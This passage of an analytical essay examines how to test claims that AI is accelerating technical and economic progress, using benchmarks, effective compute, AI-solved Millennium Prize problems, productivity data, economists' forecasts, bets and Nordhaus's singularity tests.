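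A first and a last score cannot show acceleration, however far apart they are, because they give only one rate of progress. A score near the maximum is still good evidence that AI can now do the tasks on the test, but measuring the next change in speed requires harder problems.

### More input or better use of it

AI models can improve faster because companies spend more on computing power to train them or use that power more efficiently. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its use. If a company quadruples its computing power and triples its efficiency each year, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If it then increases its computing power eightfold a year instead, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, even though efficiency is improving no faster than before.

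Reasoning models also make it harder to tell whether AI is improving faster, because they use more computing for each answer. Epoch AI lists this shift among several changes that happened around the time of the 2024 speedup. A higher score that costs ten times as much per question is a real gain in capability, but some of that gain comes from the extra spending.

Researchers can isolate efficiency gains by holding computing power fixed. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, training small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or an average of 1.9-fold a year. The average doesn't show whether efficiency was improving faster at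 the end of the period than at the beginning.

Small experiments can also miss part of the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a much larger one four times as efficient. A small test would record almost no progress, while a company that measured efficiency on ever larger runs would record a great deal. Some of that measured progress would come from the growth in computing, so an investment boom could look like faster progress in ideas.

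A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight identical chips, and the fastest time wins, so a larger budget for the final run can't help. METR (2026) found that four recent improvements were credited to AI agents as of April, though the relevant ideas may have been in the agents' training data. Contestants can still spend more on finding improvements, so the contest measures progress per unit of computing in the final run, not per unit of research effort.

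### The Millennium Prize problems

Discoveries are closer than test scores to what people mean by technological progress. The Clay Mathematics Institute drew up a well-known list of seven unsolved problems in 2000, long before AI could solve any of them, and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the first of them to be solved, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003.

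There were no more solutions until 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November of that year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Three of the seven problems now have solutions.

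Suppose the three solutions had fallen at random over the 27 calendar years from 2000 to 2026. The second would miss the first one's year with probability 26/27, and the third would miss both with probability 25/27. The chance that at least two share a year is therefore

1 − (26/27) × (25/27) = 10.8%

The chance that two would fall in the same year or in neighboring years is about 30%. The chance of two or more in 2026 is 0.4%, but that figure applies only if someone had picked 2026 in advance.

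The count alone is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a solution was ten times as likely in one unknown year of the 27 as in any other. The actual dates would be only about twice as probable under that hypothesis as under a constant rate, so someone who started with even odds between the two would end up about two-thirds confident that there had been such a year.

AI produced both of the 2026 solutions, which makes luck a considerably less likely explanation for the cluster. If it were just luck, there would be no reason for both solutions to come from a source that had never produced one before. AI also became much better at mathematics in this period, going from 5% to nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4. That is a reason to single out 2026 apart from its two solutions.

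The problems AI solved are also unlikely to be ones that people were about to solve. Mathematicians working without AI solved one problem in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025. Even if their true rate was one every five years, the chance of them solving two or more in a single year would be about 2%.

Two solutions are too few to estimate a rate, so how much AI has sped up progress on such problems is much less certain. More computing and more attention to famous problems may account for part of the increase. Like a test on which scores are close to the maximum, the list will soon have too little room left to measure further progress. At two solutions a year, the remaining four problems would be solved by the end of 2028.

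## What a sound claim about AI would have to show

People who say that AI is speeding up economic growth may mean any of four things. AI could raise output per hour once, after which growth returns to its old rate. It could bring a few decades of faster growth. It could raise the growth rate permanently, or it could make the growth rate keep rising. In the early years, the data would look much the same in all four cases.

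### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three of these possibilities with older inventions. The light bulb helped people see their work and reduced accidents, so productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once almost all workplaces had electric light, the extra growth ended, but productivity stayed at its higher level. The electric dynamo prompted further inventions, such as more flexible factory layouts, and each raised growth temporarily. Because these periods of faster growth overlapped, growth stayed high for longer. The compound microscope made research more efficient, which can raise growth permanently.

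In the invented example below, productivity used to grow 1.5% a year, and the figures show its growth rate in percent after AI arrives.

| | Year 5 | Year 15 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb: 0.7 points extra for 10 years | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dynamo: 0.7 points extra for 25 years | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Microscope: 0.7 points extra permanently | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Growth rate rises 0.14 points every year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

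US labor productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Even if AI had caused the whole increase, that figure would be consistent with every row of the table.

A permanent rise is harder to achieve than the microscope example suggests. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity falls by about 5% a year. At that rate, a tool that doubled every researcher's output once would lose its effect on growth in about 14 years. AI would have to keep making research more efficient and also help with the slow parts, since a model can generate designs for millions of new materials but laboratories still have to test them.

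The old growth rate of 1.5% a year already included the gains from smartphones, cloud computing and older kinds of machine learning, so it is not what growth would be without new technology, either. Baily and colleagues warn that generative AI may turn out to be no more important than earlier advances in information technology. If AI adds half a point a year while the gains from older technologies shrink by half a point, growth will not change.

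### One formula, two very different forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a simple formula to forecast AI's effect on TFP over ten years:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labor share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks for which using AI would pay. The cost saving is how much AI cuts labor costs on a task, and the labor share is labor's part of the task's value. The formula is based on the idea that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size.

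By Acemoglu's figures, tasks exposed to AI account for $20 of every $100 in the economy. Using AI is profitable for 23% of these tasks, or $4.60. Labor accounts for $2.46 of that, and AI saves 27% of the labor cost, or $0.66. Total factor productivity is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The inputs below come from the comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

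| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Profitable share of exposed tasks | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The exposed share differs most. The 20% comes from research on which tasks a language model could speed up considerably, and the 60% from research on the abilities that jobs require. Acemoglu's profitable share comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23% of suitable tasks. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs will keep falling by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging the results of experiments with writers and customer service workers. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment with programmers, who gained more.

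Recent data on AI use suggest that Acemoglu's inputs were too low. His first two shares, multiplied together, imply that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years, but by August 2026 Americans were already using generative AI in 5.3% of their working hours. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 30%, almost six times the current level. The comparison is rough because some AI use may not save money, and AI also does some work unattended.

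Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual growth, a wide range. They also estimate from history that productivity growth would rise by 0.8 points if AI has as large an effect as computers had in the United States after 1995, and by 1.3 points if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s. These historical comparisons give a sense of scale but are weak forecasts, because they assume that AI is as important as computers or electricity.

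Two newer studies also predict gains in TFP. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors used a similar formula for modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030, which they published with the AI company Anthropic. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add as much as 0.9 points a year over the next decade.

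The last column below shows how long it would take to detect a sustained rise of each size with 80% power, using the earlier detection formula and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Forecast | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 3,600 |
| Korinek and co-authors, modest | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| Korinek and co-authors, substantial | 0.51 | 68 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 38 |
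| Filippucci and colleagues, upper figure | 0.9 | 22 |
| Korinek and co-authors, extreme | 2.1 | 4 |

Only the extreme scenario would be reliably detectable by the end of 2030, and only if growth rises by early 2027. Aghion and Bunel's forecast covers ten years, and they expect the extra growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. That growth could therefore end long before TFP data confirmed it. Output per hour would eventually rise by more than TFP, but detecting the rise would still take about 14 years.

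### What growth of 5%, 10% or 30% would mean

Much larger forecasts come from people who work in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push economic growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that it could reach 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline but don't forecast it.

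They suggest asking how much richer people will be after 15 years, because small-sounding growth rates add up to large changes:

| Growth, percent a year | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times today's |
| 4.7 | 2 times |
| 10 | 4.2 times |
| 15 | 8.1 times |
| 30 | 51 times |

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively and point out that standard growth theory allows explosive economic growth too. Normally, each additional machine adds less than the one before because there are too few workers to run it. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. But for economic growth to explode, AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, including research, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Firms would also have to invest and find buyers for the extra output, without AI-driven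 cyberattacks destroying much of the gain.

A simple example shows why partial automation is not enough. Suppose people always want two kinds of work in equal amounts, each kind employs half of all workers, and AI makes one of them free. Everyone can then move to the other kind, and output doubles. After that, growth again depends on the work AI can't do. If the change took 15 years, it would add about 4.7 points a year to growth during that time, so growth could stay well below 10% even with half of all work automated.

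Output growth of 4–5% a year would be detectable by 2030 if it began soon. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), hours worked in nonfarm business have grown 0.4% a year since the end of 2019. If that continued, productivity would have to grow about 4% a year to produce such growth, roughly 2.5 points faster than in the previous cycle. Two or three years of data would be enough by the formula, but four or five would be safer, since productivity also grew very fast in 2002 and 2003, just before a boom ended. Output growth of 10% a year would be unmistakable if it lasted even two years.

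Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a clear test of the most extreme forecasts but a poor test of their own baseline, because they would still win if growth reached 10% a year, even though their argument would have been wrong.

### What caused the recent pickup

The cause of the recent rise in productivity growth matters because it affects how long the rise will last. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included gains from AI in its economic projections for the first time. It estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than projected, the federal deficit over ten years will be about $300 billion larger.

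The timing suggests that generative AI did not start the pickup. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research group, Syverson (2026) dates the faster growth to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. He notes that people were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, an explanation that fits the timing better. Carollo and colleagues agree about the timing but still expect AI to have large and lasting effects later. Neither argument rules out a contribution from AI since then.

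#### Did the industries that use AI speed up?

If AI is now raising productivity, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) first tested this by comparing industries' AI use with their productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity typically grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

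Industries differed in how much their contribution to national productivity growth had changed since 2010–19, but AI use accounted for only 3% of this variation. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which uses AI more.

The second comparison is better evidence about acceleration, because an industry may have been growing quickly long before it adopted AI. For example, FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector grew 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. But the sector had already averaged 7.7% a year since 2010. It also employs only 1.8% of workers, so the 6 points above its average would add about 0.1 points to national growth if weighted by employment, and more if weighted by output.

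Syverson compared each sector's contribution in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Contributions rose more in sectors that used AI more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Without retailing, which sped up a lot despite using little AI, the correlation more than doubles. Syverson admits that leaving out retailing is statistically risky. Dropping an industry after seeing that it doesn't fit is much like choosing a break date after looking at a graph.

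#### Fewer hours or better technology?

In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the economist Philip Luck offers a different explanation. Output has grown at about the same pace as in 2013–19, while annual growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. Luck thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since reduced their staff. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%.

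Luck compared this explanation with one based on AI, using differences across industries. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted where growth in hours had slowed after 2022 or where productivity had sped up. The number of extra workers an industry had kept did predict the slowdown in hours, even after he allowed for AI exposure. His industry data on productivity end in 2024, so they can't show what has happened as AI use has spread since.

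Keeping unneeded workers can only delay a productivity gain. A firm with ten surplus employees has low output per hour until they leave, and then its output per hour rises to where it would have been without them. American output per hour is now about 5% above the path it would have followed at the old growth rate, so something else must have raised it too. But Luck's explanation gives little support to AI as the cause. If surplus workers were holding productivity down in 2022, when it was close to its old path, the underlying gain had already begun by then.

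#### How much could generative AI explain?

Hours of use give a rough upper limit on generative AI's effect so far. If people use it in 5.3% of working hours and get 27% more done in those hours, total output per hour rises by 1.4%. A 40% gain would raise it by 2.1%. AI could therefore account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the 5% by which productivity exceeds its old path. This is probably an overestimate, because the experiments that measured these gains tested tasks that suit AI, but it also leaves out work that AI does unattended.

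The effect on growth may already have paused. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts the share of hours at 5.7% in mid-2025, slightly higher than the August 2026 estimate. Unless that share rises again, AI can add to growth in this way only if people get more out of each hour of use.

#### The case that gains have begun

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks the country is moving from an "investment phase," in which firms reorganize around AI, to a "harvest phase," in which the gains appear in output. This is the upturn that the productivity J-curve predicts. But the official estimate for 2025, published a month later, was 2.2%, since revised to 2.3%. Brynjolfsson said that confirming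 a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

His co-author Daniel Rock, however, suggests that the gains in today's statistics come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up (McAfee 2026, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). This avoids the timing problem. To support it, researchers would have to show that productivity growth has since sped up more at firms that adopted machine learning before 2020 than at similar firms that did not. The industry studies above don't test this, because they measure recent use of AI.

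### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson's $400 bet with Robert Gordon is a good example of a claim made in advance. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because, by his figures, growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s.

Counting from the end of 2019, Brynjolfsson needs productivity to rise by about 19.5% over the decade. By the third quarter of 2026 it had risen by about 16%. Growth of roughly 0.9% a year over the remaining three and a quarter years would be enough. If a revision lowered average annual growth since 2019 by 0.2 points, as much as the March 2026 revision raised it, he would need about 1.3% a year.

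Brynjolfsson could easily win his bet without further help from AI. If underlying growth fell back to 1.5% tomorrow, he would still have about an 80% chance of winning, assuming that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* put his chance at 66%, though there are only 14 of them.

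If Brynjolfsson won the bet, that would show that Gordon had been too pessimistic about growth, but not that AI had caused the growth. The bet doesn't specify a cause, and output per hour also rises when firms invest more in ordinary equipment or shed surplus workers. The 1.8% threshold is below the average since 1947, so typical growth for the United States would be enough. A loss wouldn't prove that AI had failed either, since Brynjolfsson could argue that the gains were late.

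A bet about AI's role would have to compare industries. For example, one side could predict that growth will rise by at least one percentage point more in the third of industries that used AI most in 2025 than in the third that used it least, relative to each industry's growth in 2010–19. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to treat outliers such as retailing.

### Nordhaus's singularity tests

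Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested the most ambitious of the four claims, that growth will keep rising. An earlier version, Nordhaus (2017), explains the mechanism with a variation on the growth accounting formula:

gY = α·(gA + gK) + (1 − α)·gL

Here K is capital that processes information, such as computers, A is its efficiency, L is labor and all other inputs, and α is capital's share of income. If computers can easily replace other inputs, firms buy more of them as they improve, and α rises toward 1. Growth then depends less and less on scarce labor. Faster growth also lets firms buy more computers, which raises growth again. If computers can't easily replace labor, α falls, and even very fast improvements in computing eventually stop mattering for growth.

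Growth can accelerate without limit only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, meaning that firms increase capital per worker by more than 1% when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more efficient every year, growth takes about 70 years to explode. A lack of acceleration today therefore doesn't rule out such an explosion later in the century.

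Nordhaus looked for six signs that such a process was under way. The table gives his 2017 results and the July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. Brynjolfsson directs the lab.

| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Rising productivity growth | No | Neutral |
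| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Rising information share of capital | Yes, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Rapid growth hidden by mismeasurement | No | Dropped: hard to measure |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income passed 80%. That share was around 40% and rising by just under half a percentage point a year, so he projected that it would reach 80% in about 2100. This date is not very informative, because a straight-line projection assumes that the trend won't accelerate, and the tests are supposed to find out whether it will.

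He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest. If they were, fast-improving industries would make up more of the economy and growth would rise. He found a slight shift the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is evidence against one of Moll and Imas's conditions for explosive growth, that people keep spending heavily on what AI automates.

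The Stanford lab added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. It rates two as strong evidence of a coming transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence" overall. The six neutral measures include output growth, labor productivity growth and TFP growth.

Even the two strong ratings are weak evidence of acceleration. The lab compares each measure with what would be likely if it had stayed around its 2010 level, so a series that has risen steadily for decades can get a strong rating by continuing to rise. According to the lab's notes, both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock are continuing their historical upward trends. The lab deliberately counts the persistence of a trend as evidence, but someone who claims that AI has changed the trend needs to show that these shares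 are rising faster than before.

### A checklist

A testable claim about AI and growth has to specify seven things in advance. The example in the right-hand column describes a large acceleration, with TFP growing as fast as it did in 1948–73.

| | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What is speeding up | TFP in US private nonfarm business |
| Scale | Percentage growth, yearly additions or another unit | Percent a year |
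| Baseline | The earlier rate to compare with | 0.6%, the average for 2007–19 |
| Window | Start and end dates, including any expected delay | 2027 to 2034 |
| Predicted size | How large the change will be | A rise of 1.5 points, to 2.1% |
| Rival causes | How to separate AI from other explanations | Growth rises most in the industries that used AI most in 2026, after allowing for investment, utilization and surplus workers |
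| Refuting result | What would show the claim to be wrong | Average growth below 1.1% |

If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, eight years of true 2.1% growth would produce a measured average below 1.1% only about 3% of the time. An average above 1.6% would be hard to explain by chance if true growth had stayed at 0.6%, though the industry comparison would still have to show that AI was the cause. An average between 1.1% and 1.6% would be inconclusive.
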